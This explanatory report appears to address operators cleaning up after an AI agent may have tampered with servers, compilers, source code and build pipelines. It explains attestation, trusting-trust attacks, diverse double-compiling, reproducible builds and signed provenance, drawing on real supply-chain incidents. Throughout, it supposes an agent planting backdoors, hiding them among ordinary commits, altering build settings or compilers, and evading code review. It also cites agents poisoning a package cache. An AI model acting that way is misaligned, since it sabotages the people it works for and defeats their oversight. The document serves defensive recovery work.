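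On a rented virtual machine, the provider usually supplies a simulated TPM. Its report covers the virtual machine's startup but not the physical server's firmware, which is left to the provider. In every case, the operator needs a verifier that the agent could not change. The reference values, like Copilot's starting fingerprints, must not come from an already altered machine.

### NIST's guidelines for firmware

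Attestation detects some changes but does not repair them. NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, known as SP 800-193, set out three duties for the makers of computers and components:

- Protection means preventing unauthorised changes, for example by accepting only signed firmware updates.
- Detection means finding unauthorised changes to firmware and important settings before the machine uses them.
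- Recovery means restoring the firmware and settings to a sound state after an attack or a fault.

The guidelines cover more than the boot firmware. *Turn Your Platform into a Fortress of Resilience*, a summary by the firmware supplier AMI, lists management controllers, disks, network controllers and graphics processors. Graphics processors matter for companies that run AI models, whose servers may each contain eight or more.

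A machine can perform some of the duties without the others. AMI explains that a "Protected" machine resists changes but may not be able to recover from one, while a "Recoverable" machine can detect damage and repair it. A "Resilient" machine meets all the guidelines. Buyers therefore need to find out which level a product meets, and for which components.

An operator cannot add most of these features after an incident, because the manufacturer has to build them in. Recovery may also restore old firmware that still contains the flaw the agent used, so staff need to update it afterwards.

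### Proving a device clean with fewer assumptions

Some researchers have tried to verify devices without a trusted chip. In *SWATT* (2004), Seshadri, Perrig and colleagues had a small device calculate a checksum over its whole memory, in a random order that the verifier chose. Malware could produce the right answer from a saved copy of the original contents, but it would have to check at every step whether the calculation had reached the altered part of memory, causing a delay the verifier could measure. On the test device, this check made the calculation 13 per cent slower, so a calculation that took 10 seconds on an unmodified device would take at least 11.3 seconds on a compromised one.

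*Pioneer* (2005), by Seshadri, Luk and colleagues, applied the idea to PC processors. The verifier must know the exact processor and its speed. It must also be sure that nobody can write a faster version of the calculation and that the device is not forwarding the work to a faster computer. Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues (2009) demonstrated ways around several timed schemes for small devices, though Perrig and van Doorn, two of SWATT's designers, disputed their results. Kovah, Kallenberg and colleagues (2012) later used timing to detect altered code on Windows computers across ten network links, even though cheating slowed the calculation by only 1.7 per cent on average. Their result is encouraging, but they tested particular attacks, and a cleverer one might slow the calculation less.

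Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik replaced the time limit with a memory limit in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010). The verifier sends enough random data to fill all of the device's writable memory, and the device has to prove that it stored everything. Random data cannot be compressed, so if malware keeps 10 of 100 units of memory for itself, the remaining 90 cannot hold 100 units of data. Instead of sending it all back, the device can return a short code calculated from the data. The key for this calculation comes at the end of the data, so the device cannot discard the data as it arrives and still calculate the code.

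Filling a server with 1 terabyte of memory and a 10-terabyte disk in this way would take about two and a half hours at 10 gigabits per second. The harder part is accounting for all the storage. Solid-state disks contain spare memory hidden from the operating system, and every component with its own firmware also has memory. Malware could survive in any part that the verifier left out.

Virgil Gligor and Maverick Woo took this approach furthest in *Establishing Software Root of Trust Unconditionally* (2019). Their verifier chooses random values that define a polynomial, which the device evaluates over its memory contents. They proved a minimum for the time and memory this takes on a detailed mathematical model of a computer. Within that model, the proof rules out a faster program, while SWATT's designers could only argue that nobody would find one. If the correct answer arrives in time, the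 device has no room for hidden content, except with a small probability. "Unconditionally" means without secrets, trusted hardware modules or any limit on the attacker's computing power, but the method still depends on other assumptions.

| Method | Main assumptions | Use on real computers |
|---|---|---|
| Timed checksum | Known processor and speed, no faster program, no outside help | Experiments on small devices and PCs |
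| Secure erasure | Known size of all writable memory, a small unchangeable program, no outside help | Tests on small devices |
| Gligor and Woo's method | Full specifications of the chipset and device controllers, true random numbers, a trusted verifier beside the machine | Early speed measurements on ordinary hardware |

None of these methods is routinely used in server recovery. Manufacturers rarely publish the full specifications that Gligor and Woo's method requires, and a modern server contains many controllers from different companies. Today, an operator with a suspect server must trust some of its hardware, rewrite the firmware chips from outside, or replace the machine.

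### Replacing the device

Barracuda chose to replace compromised devices in 2023, after intruders exploited a flaw in its Email Security Gateway, which checks incoming email for malware. Krebs on Security (2023) reports that the company found the flaw on 19 May and sent a patch to all affected devices the next day. The attacks appeared to have started in October 2022. On 6 June, Barracuda told customers that compromised devices "must be immediately replaced regardless of patch version level".

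After Barracuda urged customers to replace their ESG devices, the security company Rapid7 inferred that the malware might persist at a level that wiping would not reach, according to ADMIN Magazine's *Barracuda Urges Replacement of ESG Devices*. That inference was reasonable, but Barracuda's advice does not prove that there was a firmware implant. A manufacturer might also recommend replacement because examining every device would take too long, and the intruders had probably had about seven months to make changes.

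An email gateway is much cheaper to replace than a cluster of AI servers. Replacement makes most sense for machines where the agent controlled the hardware and staff cannot rewrite every firmware chip from outside. Returning a rented server passes the problem to the provider, and possibly to the next customer, unless the operator reports what happened. Staff should also give the new machine fresh passwords, certificates and keys. Cisco advises owners of a compromised firewall to treat its whole configuration as untrusted, and copying that configuration to new hardware could give an intruder working credentials there.

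## Compilers that cannot be trusted, and how to check them

A team that replaces a server still has to install software on the new one, and a compiler produced most of that software. If an altered compiler put a backdoor into those programs, reading their source code would not reveal it, and rebuilding them with the same compiler would put it back.

### Thompson's altered compiler

Ken Thompson explained the problem in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He began with a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. Such a program can carry any amount of extra code, which it also copies.

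Thompson then showed that a compiler can retain information that its source code no longer contains. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it compiles, so each version builds the next. His example is a new symbol, \v, for the vertical tab character. The programmer first writes in the compiler's source that \v means character number 11, then builds this version with the existing compiler. The new compiler can process \v, so the programmer can now replace the number in the source with \v itself. The number 11 is no longer in the source, but each compiler puts it into the next one it builds.

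A backdoor in a compiler can survive after it has been removed from the source code. Thompson altered a compiler so that when it compiled the Unix login program, it added a second password that he knew. When it compiled a new version of the compiler, it added both alterations to that version. He could then delete the alterations from the source code, and every compiler built from the clean source with the altered compiler would still contain them.

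Thompson credited the idea to an Air Force report on the security of Multics, an early operating system, but could not find the reference. Paul Karger and Roger Schell wrote the report in 1974. Wheeler (2005), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, quotes their warning that such a trap door "can maintain itself, even when the compiler is recompiled". Karger and Schell considered it more complex than other trap doors but quite practical.

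Thompson also tried the altered compiler on another group at Bell Labs. According to *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a bug made the compiler grow by one byte each time the group rebuilt it. They noticed the growth and experimented until they broke the self-copying part, but Thompson was not sure they ever realised what it was. Forty years after the lecture, the programmer Russ Cox (2023) published Thompson's original code with notes in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*. Garcia (2023), who had always wondered whether the attack was only a thought experiment, replied to Cox in *trusting trust code*.

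An altered compiler has to recognise its own source code to copy the alteration, so a large enough change to that source can end the backdoor even if no one has noticed it. Wheeler warns defenders not to count on this, because an intruder can prepare for such changes.

### Diverse double-compiling

Staff cannot check a compiler for tampering simply by rebuilding it from source. If they rebuild it with itself, the alteration is copied into the result. If they use a different compiler, the result will differ from the suspect program even when neither compiler has been altered, because two compilers rarely produce the same machine instructions from the same source code.

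Henry Spencer, a programmer, suggested a way around this in 1998, and Wheeler developed it into a method called diverse double-compiling. The method needs a second compiler, which Wheeler calls the trusted compiler, and the source code of both the suspect compiler and its parent, the compiler that built it. The parent is often an earlier version of the same compiler.

1. Staff first rebuild the suspect compiler in the usual way, with its parent, and check that they get the same program again. If they don't, the build is not repeatable and they have to fix that before going on.
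2. The trusted compiler compiles the parent's source code.
3. The program from step 2 compiles the suspect compiler's source code.
4. Staff compare the program from step 3 with the suspect compiler, bit for bit.

The program from step 2 contains different instructions from the original parent, but it should do the same job. When it compiles the suspect's source code in step 3, it should therefore produce exactly what an unaltered parent would have produced. Neither the suspect program nor the original parent runs in steps 2 and 3, so a hidden alteration in either cannot copy itself.

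In symbols, let c(s, X) be the program that compiler X produces from source code s. If A is the suspect compiler, P its parent and T the trusted compiler, the test is whether

c(s_A, c(s_P, T)) = A.

Suppose a compiler builds itself, so that the suspect and its parent have the same source code. The numbers of instructions below are invented.

| Step | Clean compiler | Tampered compiler |
|---|---|---|
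| Suspect program | 1,000 instructions | 1,040 instructions, including 40 hidden ones |
| 1. Suspect compiles its own source | The same 1,000 | The same 1,040 |
| 2. Trusted compiler compiles the source | 1,300 instructions that do the same job | 1,300 instructions that do the same job |
| 3. Result of step 2 compiles the source | The same 1,000 as the suspect | 1,000, without the hidden 40 |
| 4. Comparison | Match | Mismatch |

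The tampered compiler passes the first check because it reproduces itself exactly, including the hidden part. The comparison in step 4 exposes it. The trusted compiler in this example is less efficient and needs 1,300 instructions, but this doesn't affect the comparison because differences in how it generates instructions disappear in step 3.

### What a match proves

The conclusion depends on several assumptions:

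- The trusted compiler, and the machine and tools that staff use for the test, do not contain the same alteration as the suspect.
- The trusted compiler interprets the parent's source code as the programmers intended.
- The parent compiler is deterministic, which means that it produces the same output whenever it receives the same input and settings.
- Staff have the correct source code for both the suspect and its parent, and a faithful copy of the suspect program.

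Under the first assumption, the trusted compiler can be slow, full of faults or even malicious, provided that nothing in it affects this test in the same way as the alteration in the suspect compiler. To pass the test, an intruder has to tamper with both compilers, and the defender can choose the trusted one after the intruder has finished.

If the assumptions hold, a match proves that the suspect program corresponds to its source code and contains nothing extra. It doesn't prove that the source is harmless, so someone still has to read it. Programmers are used to reading source code, whereas reading the machine instructions of a whole compiler is impractical.

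Reviewers can also miss a backdoor by reading the wrong version of the source. Wheeler describes an intruder who adds a self-copying alteration to the source of version 2 of a compiler and removes it from version 3. If version 2 was used to build version 3, the compiled version 3 still contains the backdoor, although its source is clean. A reviewer who compares only the sources of versions 1 and 3 will miss it. An agent that has maintained a compiler for months could have made and reversed such a change among its ordinary edits, so staff need to examine the source of every version used to build another, or run the test on each release.

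A mismatch requires investigation, but it often has an innocent cause. Wheeler found two such causes when he first tried the method on tcc, a small C compiler, with the much larger GCC as the trusted compiler. One was that tcc mishandled certain small numbers. The other was that it stored a 10-byte value in 12 bytes and didn't set the last two, so they held whatever was already in memory. After he corrected both, the compiler and its supporting library matched exactly.

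Wheeler's test on tcc showed that the method works, but it is weak evidence that tcc was clean. He used GCC for the check, and GCC had also built the first tcc in the chain he was checking, so an alteration in GCC could have affected both sides of the comparison. He also assumed that everything else on the machine had not been tampered with.

*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009), a doctoral dissertation, extends the method to compilers that don't build themselves and formally proves that it works when its assumptions hold. Wheeler also applied the method to a small Lisp compiler, a deliberately corrupted version of that compiler, and GCC. The corrupted version tested whether the method detects a real alteration, and the GCC test showed that it is practical for a large compiler in everyday use.

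### Reproducible builds

Known attacks on build tools have mostly been simpler than Thompson's, which needed a compiler that could copy its own alteration. In 2015, developers downloaded a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's programming tools, which added malicious code to the apps they built. The security company FireEye estimated that more than 4,000 apps were affected. In the attack on the software company SolarWinds, an implant on the build system replaced one source file when the compiler started.

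An independent rebuild can expose this kind of tampering. *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026) defines a build as reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can create bit-for-bit identical copies of the result. Several outside parties can then agree on whether someone compromised a build (Reproducible Builds, 2026). If SolarWinds' build had been reproducible, a rebuild from the same source code on a clean machine would have produced a different program from the one the company shipped.

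Most builds that fail to reproduce do so for mundane reasons. The most common are timestamps and folder names from the build machine, which end up in the finished program. These differences are a security problem because they could hide real tampering.

Debian, a widely used version of Linux, has made the most visible progress in 2026. Since November 2024, a public service has rebuilt the packages that Debian distributes and compared the results. Levsen, who works on the service, presented these figures on 9 May. They are for ordinary 64-bit PCs unless the table names another processor.

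| Part of Debian | Packages reproduced | Source packages with failures |
|---|---|---|
| Next release, "forky" | 97.2% | 512 |
| Next release, for RISC-V processors | 91.6% | 338 |
| Current release, "trixie" | 95.6% | 803 |
| Security updates for the current release | 82.7% | 15 |
| Newer software adapted for the current release | 83.5% | 32 |

The security updates are a small group, but their lower reproducibility rate is awkward for an operator who needs to install them while recovering from an incident. Even when the overall rate is high, any given machine may have some packages that are not reproducible. One altered package is enough for a backdoor, and 60 of the 2,268 packages on the example system that Levsen checked were not reproducible.

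Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced in May that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". Debian's software now blocks new packages from the next release if they cannot be reproduced, along with existing packages that have stopped being reproducible. According to Levsen, however, packages that were already unreproducible can stay for now, and the release team can grant exceptions and ignore results for some types of processor.

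Coverage elsewhere is mixed. Volunteers run about five rebuilding services for Arch Linux and one for Fedora. In April, Reproducible Builds reported that researchers had presented a decentralised system for monitoring builds in NixOS, another version of Linux, and that openSUSE had added verification to its build service. Cannon (2026) writes in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI* that PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, still has no defined way to do reproducible builds. Cannon thinks such builds could work without extra effort from package publishers.

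Reproducible builds do not solve Thompson's problem on their own. Debian's service recreates the original build environment, including the compiler. If Debian's compiler contained a self-copying backdoor, every rebuild would reproduce it and match the original exactly. Diverse double-compiling can detect such a backdoor. It needs a deterministic compiler, so work on reproducible builds also makes compilers easier to check.

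### An altered tool that is not a compiler

Thompson said he could have used any program that handles other programs for his attack. In *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with strip, a small tool that removes unneeded information from finished programs. They altered one copy in the bootstrap seed of NixOS, the set of about 20 ready-made programs from which NixOS builds everything else. Each copy of strip then passed the alteration to the next, although the source code was clean throughout.

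The researchers built a complete graphical installer with the altered tool. Of the 3,791 programs they could start from the command line, 3,790 printed a harmless marker showing that they carried the alteration. The exception was Firefox, whose build skips strip. Every package still built and no functional test failed, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem.

Malka and colleagues argue that neither standard check would find an altered `strip` utility. Diverse double-compiling replaces the compiler, but the same altered `strip` may process the results on both sides of the comparison. A reproducible build that starts from the same seed reproduces the alteration exactly.

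They are right about both checks as people usually carry them out. But Wheeler had already allowed for this in 2005. He suggested that a tester treat the whole set of tools as suspect and rebuild all of it in a different environment, so that the comparison would expose an altered `strip`. This takes far more work than checking one compiler, and the tester needs a complete second set of tools from another source.

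### Building from 357 bytes

Another approach is to make the seed, the ready-made programs from which a build starts, small enough for a person to check. Guix, a system for installing and building software, once started from a seed of about 250 megabytes, which the project described as practically impossible to audit. In 2023, the project announced in *The Full-Source Bootstrap* a collection of more than 22,000 packages that starts from a 357-byte program.

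That program, hex0, turns pairs of hexadecimal digits into bytes. Its source code is a text file that lists the program's 357 bytes as 714 hexadecimal digits, with comments. Since the text and the program correspond digit by digit, someone can compare them by hand without a compiler. Guix therefore counts the program itself as source code.

Each program in the chain then builds a slightly more capable one. Hex0 builds hex1, and a few more steps lead to M2-Planet, a compiler for a simple form of C. M2-Planet builds Mes, which includes a fuller C compiler, and Guix then builds the standard GNU tools in a more traditional way. No step in this chain requires a large ready-made compiler.

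LWN's *The Guix (almost) full-source bootstrap* (2023) adds "almost" to the name with some justification, because the chain runs on an existing Linux kernel and on a processor and firmware that someone else made. Guix also uses a ready-made copy of Guile, a programming language, to run its build steps, and *Germ as Bootstrap Guile* describes work on replacing it. An altered kernel could in principle change a program as the chain builds it. The chain ensures only that the tools come from readable source code, which people still have to read.

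Some projects are trying to reduce what must still be trusted. Wheeler points to builder-hex0, a tiny kernel for running such a chain without a ready-made operating system, and to a computer that Gabriel Somlo built on a reprogrammable chip. Somlo's machine can compile its own software and hardware design, but in 2020 it ran at about 65 megahertz, far slower than an ordinary PC.

Diverse double-compiling can also check programs in the chain. Developers rebuilt the Mes compiler on Guix, Nix and Debian with three major versions of GCC and got identical results. Wheeler welcomes this as the first publicly acknowledged use of the method on a working compiler apart from his own tests. He considers the evidence limited, however, because the three systems share many components. The developers later added tcc, which strengthens the evidence somewhat.

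### After an agent has had access to a build server

An agent that could write to one company's build server is in a weaker position than Thompson, who controlled the compiler at its origin. Most companies install a compiler that somebody else built, so staff can read the server's disk from a clean system and compare the compiler with the publisher's copy. If the two are identical, the agent did not alter the compiler, and diverse double-compiling is unnecessary unless the publisher is also under suspicion. The same comparison works for strip and the other standard build tools.

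Even if the build tools match, the build may not be trustworthy, because an agent might have changed a setting or script that controls the compiler. It could do this without intending to create a backdoor. For example, it might switch off a security feature to make a test pass, and every later release would then lack that feature. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face has reported an altered compiler, and an agent seems much more likely to leave behind a changed setting than a self-copying compiler backdoor.

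The best check for changed settings is to rebuild a release on a machine the agent never reached, using source code and build instructions that staff have reviewed, and compare the result with the version in use. If the build is not reproducible, staff can judge whether the differences matter. Wheeler thinks this is reasonable when deciding whether to install an outside package, but warns that showing a difference is harmless is extremely difficult when an adversary may have put it there. For a company's own software, replacing the old release with the new build is usually safer.

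Diverse double-compiling is useful when staff have no known-good copy of a compiler to compare with. The company may maintain its own version, the agent may have worked on the compiler for so long that every available copy dates from after the agent started, or the agent may have contributed to the project that publishes it. In these cases staff need a second compiler that the agent could not reach.

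A compiler from a different supplier does not meet this requirement if it arrives through a server the agent controlled. It could be a substitute, like the image that agents planted in OpenAI's package cache. Wheeler advises against simply downloading old versions from the internet and prefers protected copies on original media, which staff can check against other copies. The test should run on an isolated machine that staff built from trustworthy media.

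A compiler that predates the suspect compiler and has no common origin with it is very unlikely to contain an alteration aimed at the suspect. For the same reason, a compiler on a disc from before the company used any agents would make a good starting point, even if it is slow and lacks modern features. If it cannot compile newer source code, staff can first use it to build a somewhat newer compiler.

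Even if the compiler is clean today, programs that an altered one built last month may still be compromised, so staff need to identify them. Cannon notes that reproducible builds require a record of the software used in each build, so people can identify programs built with a compromised tool even when they can't reproduce them exactly. If the agent could edit those records, it is safer to rebuild everything the server produced while the agent had access.

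A coding agent may itself be one of the build tools. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) found that poisoned test tasks could lead self-modifying agents to write insecure code in later, ordinary work, and that this often persisted after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks. In the paper's examples, the contamination was in instructions and tools that the agents had written for themselves, so a person could read it, unlike Thompson's alteration.

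### Compilers written by AI

Wheeler suggested in 2005 that a defender could write a second compiler from scratch, since it can be slow and needs to compile only one program. AI has made this much cheaper. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment at Anthropic in February 2026 in which sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for just under $20,000. It could build the Linux kernel for three types of processor.

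No one has published an account of using this compiler for diverse double-compiling. It could not compile a current version of GCC directly, because GCC is now written in C++. An operator would have to start with an older version of GCC or a smaller compiler such as tcc.

The compiler's early faults were fairly serious. Regehr (2026), a researcher who tests compilers, cites results showing that it produced wrong programs for 14 of 101 test cases from one tool and 5 of 101 from another. He then gave the failures he found to OpenAI's Codex, which made 11 corrections. After these corrections, about 200,000 overnight tests with each tool found no more wrong programs.

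Faults like these are rarely dangerous in diverse double-compiling, but they can waste staff time. A faulty compiler will probably cause a mismatch, as tcc did in Wheeler's test, and staff will have to find out why. It could cause a false match only by adding exactly the same hidden instructions as the tampered compiler.

Whether the compiler counts as independent depends partly on its tools. Anthropic's agents had no internet access and used only Rust's standard library, but Carlini gave them GCC as a reference for finding faults. The compiler also used GCC for one stage of building Linux on ordinary PCs, and the demonstration used GCC's assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program. An operator who suspects GCC would have to replace those parts and also check the Rust compiler that builds the new compiler.

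The model's training is another shared origin. Regehr points out that the training data for Codex contains many C compilers, and the same is presumably true of Claude. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reports that Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the compiler and saw a competent textbook design. A familiar design does not make the compiler unsuitable as a check, because two compilers can follow the same textbook without containing the same backdoor.

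The check is harder to judge if the suspect agent and the author of the second compiler are the same model. They might have the same aims and similar ideas about where to hide a backdoor. Even so, similar backdoors would not pass the check, because the comparison requires identical bits. Two agents working separately would be unlikely to produce identical bits by chance, but matching would be easier if the second could see the tampered compiler or the first agent's notes. An operator who uses the same model should therefore have it work on an isolated machine, without access to the suspect compiler or anything the earlier agent wrote.

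This argument rests on how the method works. There appears to be no published experiment that tests it or measures how often separate runs of one model would hide the same code in a compiler. It is also unclear how much independence an operator gains by using another company's model, which may have learned from much of the same public code. Regehr used a second company's model, Codex, to correct the compiler, but Codex fixed particular faults and did not review the other 100,000 lines, and Regehr did not try to understand the compiler either.

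A proof of correctness could make it matter less who wrote the compiler. CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy, has a machine-checked proof that it preserves the meaning of the programs it compiles. Wheeler accepts formal proof as one way to justify trust in the second compiler. But the operator also needs evidence that the running program is the one the proof describes, because a proof about source code would not have exposed Thompson's alteration.

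For now, an old compiler written by people is the better choice for the main test, if a protected copy is available and can compile the source code. Claude, for example, cannot have written the version of tcc that Wheeler tested in 2005. An AI-written compiler is a useful additional check, especially if it was written by a model from a different family than the suspect, because an intruder would have to defeat both tests. If the only compiler available was written by a model from the suspect's own family, a mismatch still deserves a full investigation, but a match is weaker evidence, and nobody has measured how much weaker.

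## Source code and packages the agent could have changed

If an agent wrote a backdoor into the source code, even an uncompromised compiler will build it into the program, and neither diverse double-compiling nor a clean rebuild will reveal it. Staff therefore have to examine the source code itself and the packages it uses, which are ready-made code that a build downloads from elsewhere.

### Choosing a version to trust

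Most companies keep their source code in Git. Git identifies each commit by a hash of its files, author's name, date and the previous commit's identifier, so the commits form a hash chain, like a tamper-evident log. If staff recorded the latest identifier just before the agent's first day, in a place the agent could not write to, they can confirm that nobody has since changed the earlier history. Without that record, the dates in the repository prove little, because anyone making a commit can enter any date and author's name.

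The author name on a commit may not show who wrote the code, even when nobody intends to deceive. Coding agents often work on a developer's computer and commit changes under the developer's name, so a search for the agent's own account would miss those changes. Developers also edit and build on the agent's code, so a commit written by a person may contain some of the agent's work.

A team can revert to the last commit before the agent had access, but this also discards later security fixes. In *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises*, Filippo describes a project that had fixed a flaw in its automated build settings. Intruders still exploited the flaw through an old branch where the settings hadn't been fixed.

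Staff can instead keep the current code and review every change since the agent arrived. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) gives an idea of the work involved. Intruders could change code at Grafana Labs, a maker of monitoring software, for about two and a half days in May 2026. Within a day of confirming the intrusion, the company had reverted all changes made by the accounts the intruders used. It then froze all but critical changes for more than eight days while staff finished checking. They scanned 1,200 repositories and carried out 2,300 reviews of pull requests in one critical repository alone.

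Reviewing an agent's changes would take much longer. If an agent made 40 changes every working day for six months, it would make about 5,000 in total. At 20 minutes each, reviewing them would take nearly 1,700 hours, or roughly a year of one person's work.

Grafana Labs writes that intruders downloaded its code but did not alter it, although its own timeline lists a malicious commit on 14 May. Mandiant, a security company Grafana hired, reported finding no evidence of tampering in public repositories or in production repositories delivered to users. This narrower claim fits the timeline better.

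The remaining choice is to rewrite the critical parts, such as the login code, permission checks and build scripts, and keep the rest. This can work even if some of the agent's malicious changes remain, because an attack may need all of them. Wang, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *PRWeaver*, built 208 attacks that each needed at least two separate changes, and confirmed that leaving out any one disabled the attack. However, they designed the attacks that way, and a real agent could leave two backdoors that work independently.

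If the agent had access for only a few weeks, it is usually best to go back to the version from before that access and add the useful changes again one at a time, after review. After a year of access, that would mean rebuilding much of the product, so it is more realistic to rewrite the critical parts and review the rest, although staff can't call the result known-good in the strict sense.

### SolarWinds and XZ Utils

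In 2020, investigators found a backdoor in updates to Orion, SolarWinds' network management software, that SolarWinds had signed and distributed. An implant on the build system had added the backdoor without changing the source code in the repository, so code review would not have found it, but comparing the release with a clean rebuild would have exposed it.

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. A contributor spent more than two years earning the trust of its maintainer, who was under pressure to hand over access. In early 2024 the contributor published releases with a backdoor that let its owner into servers through OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in remotely.

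The backdoor was split between the project's repository and a release file that did not match it. The repository contained the hidden program, disguised as test data, but only the release file contained the build instructions that activated it. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) places the backdoor in the repository, while Filippo places it in the release file, so each is partly right.

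Comparing the release file with the repository would have revealed the extra instructions. The difference might not have seemed suspicious in 2024, though, because release files often contained generated files that were not in the repository. A rebuild would have helped only if it started from the repository. Linux distributions built XZ from the release file, and even an untampered rebuild from that file would have reproduced the backdoor.

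None of these checks caught the backdoor. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it while investigating why logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. A backdoor that slowed logins less might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

### How provenance works

Provenance, in this context, is a signed record of how somebody made a file. Three open projects provide most of the machinery. SLSA sets requirements for the record and for the build service, in-toto defines a format for the record, and Sigstore provides signing and a public log. A typical release goes as follows:

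1. A build service fetches a particular commit and builds the package.
2. It calculates a digest of the finished file.
3. It writes a statement that links this digest to the source repository, the commit, the builder and the build settings.
4. The build obtains a short-lived identity token from the service. Sigstore accepts the token as proof of identity and issues a certificate for signing the statement.
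5. Sigstore adds the signature to its public log, which is a Merkle tree.
6. A user who downloads the package checks the digest, the signature and the log entry, and confirms that the source and builder are the expected ones.

The strength of this record depends on the build service. At SLSA's Build Level 1, the record only has to exist. At Level 2, a hosted service has to produce and sign it. Level 3 also requires the service to prevent builds from influencing one another and to keep signing secrets away from the code it is building.

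A valid Level 2 record protects well against an impostor who publishes a package under a similar name, because the impostor can't produce a record from the real project's repository. It protects less well against an agent that works inside the real project.

### What an agent with the builder's identity could sign

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious package versions under the name of TanStack, which makes free tools for web developers. Publishing them on npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages, took six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The attack was part of a campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud, whose self-spreading worm reached more than 170 packages.

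SLSA (2026) explains that the attackers placed malicious files in a cache that TanStack's release build later used. Their code then ran inside the real build and copied its identity token, which let them sign packages as TanStack's official builder. The records correctly named TanStack's repository, its release procedure and GitHub's build service, so a user who checked all three would have found nothing wrong.

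An agent that held such a token could sign any file as the output of that project's build, but not as the output of another project's. The signatures would remain in the public log, so staff can list everything signed under the project's identity and compare it with the releases they meant to publish. They also need npm's publication history, since someone with an ordinary npm password or token may be able to publish a package without provenance.

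SLSA disputes several reports that the TanStack provenance records were SLSA Level 3, because npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. It argues that a real Level 3 service would have blocked the poisoned cache. That argument is convincing for the TanStack attack, since Level 3 forbids both the shared cache and the exposed token. But projects on GitHub reach Level 3 by using a shared build procedure, and they must trust whoever controls it. If the agent's job was to maintain that procedure, Level 3 gives little reassurance.

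Isolation would not have stopped an attack on 1 June. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attackers used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to add malicious commits without code review. They then started the normal build, which published at least 32 packages with valid provenance. The provenance correctly identified the malicious source code that the packages were built from. SLSA has a separate Source Track for this problem, which records who made a commit and whether it met the project's review rules. A user who required such a record could have rejected the Red Hat packages.

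The checks that would have caught these four attacks differ:

| Attack | Where the malicious code entered | What would have caught it | What would have missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Build machine, during compilation | Rebuild from the repository on another machine | Review of the repository |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | Test data in the repository and build instructions in the release file | Comparison of the release file with the repository | Rebuild from the release file |
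| TanStack, May 2026 | Cache used by the release build | Rebuild from the repository without that cache | Check of the signature and build record |
| Red Hat, June 2026 | Commits that nobody had reviewed | Rule that releases must come from reviewed commits | Rebuild from the same commits |

Both build runs that published malicious packages at TanStack ended in failure, which was also an easy warning sign to check for. A test step had caught a problem after the packages went out. Standard provenance tools don't check whether the run succeeded. SLSA suggests an alert whenever a failed run publishes something, which could have cut the exposure by hours.

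### Stolen tokens and the npm worms

The original Shai-Hulud worm spread through npm in 2025 without needing to defeat provenance. It used stolen npm tokens to publish malicious package versions, whose scripts ran on installation and stole more tokens. Filippo attributes two of the compromises in the survey to exposed long-lived credentials, and says three more probably had the same cause. In another five, such credentials helped attackers who had already got in another way.

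The usual remedy is to replace these credentials with tokens that expire soon after a build. The TanStack attack got around this by stealing a token during the build and using it immediately. Short-lived tokens still help, because an agent can't keep one and use it a month later. The TanStack malware also stole credentials from Grafana Labs' build machines on 11 May, and the company replaced all but one that day. The one it missed still worked on 14 May, when attackers used it to make their first malicious commit. They then used it to copy all of the company's repositories.

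### How often review finds a planted flaw

Build records can show which source code a program was built from, but someone still has to review that code. Wang and colleagues tested how well AI reviewers do this. They had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write attacks on ten real software projects, such as changes that let a user redeem a gift card improperly. They ran each attack to confirm that it worked, then gave the changes to three review tools, including Claude Code itself, in six combinations of tool and model.

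The reviewers caught 50 to 60 per cent of the attacks when they examined one change at a time. Splitting an attack over several changes altered the detection rate by at most five percentage points. But when the reviewers received a large batch of changes that included many harmless ones, they caught only 16 to 22 per cent. A plausible description that covered both the harmful and the harmless parts of a change lowered the detection rate by 10 to 18 percentage points.

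These figures matter because a team with 5,000 changes to check will be tempted to give an AI the whole history at once. If staff start with a 30 per cent chance that the agent planted a flaw, as in the scanning example, and ignore false alarms, a clean result from a review that catches 55 per cent of such flaws lowers the chance to about 16 per cent. If the review catches only 19 per cent, a clean result lowers it to about 26 per cent, which is hardly worth the effort. The models tested were older and smaller than the best now available, so current ones may do better, but having them review changes individually is still sensible.

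A reviewer can also reject a harmful change for the wrong reason. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) points out that tests which count only correct rejections miss this. It may do no harm in ordinary development, because the change stays out, but during a clean-up staff might fix the fault the reviewer named and leave the backdoor in place. The paper's tool, PRGuard, describes a suspected flaw precisely and then tests that description against the rest of the code. It found twelve previously undisclosed flaws in five real repositories.

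Lily, a tool by Kokkonis and colleagues, runs programs instead of reading them. It feeds a new version of a program large numbers of generated inputs for ten minutes and records which kinds of request the program makes to the operating system. It raises an alarm if an input causes a pattern of requests that is unusual for the new version and that the old version doesn't produce. For example, it would raise an alarm if a new version of a file server started opening a command prompt for one particular username.

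| | Backdoors detected | False alarms on safe versions | Versions tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual commits | 90% | 0.2% | 13 with backdoors, 432 safe |
| Whole releases | 83% | 4.3% | 50 with backdoors, 50 safe |

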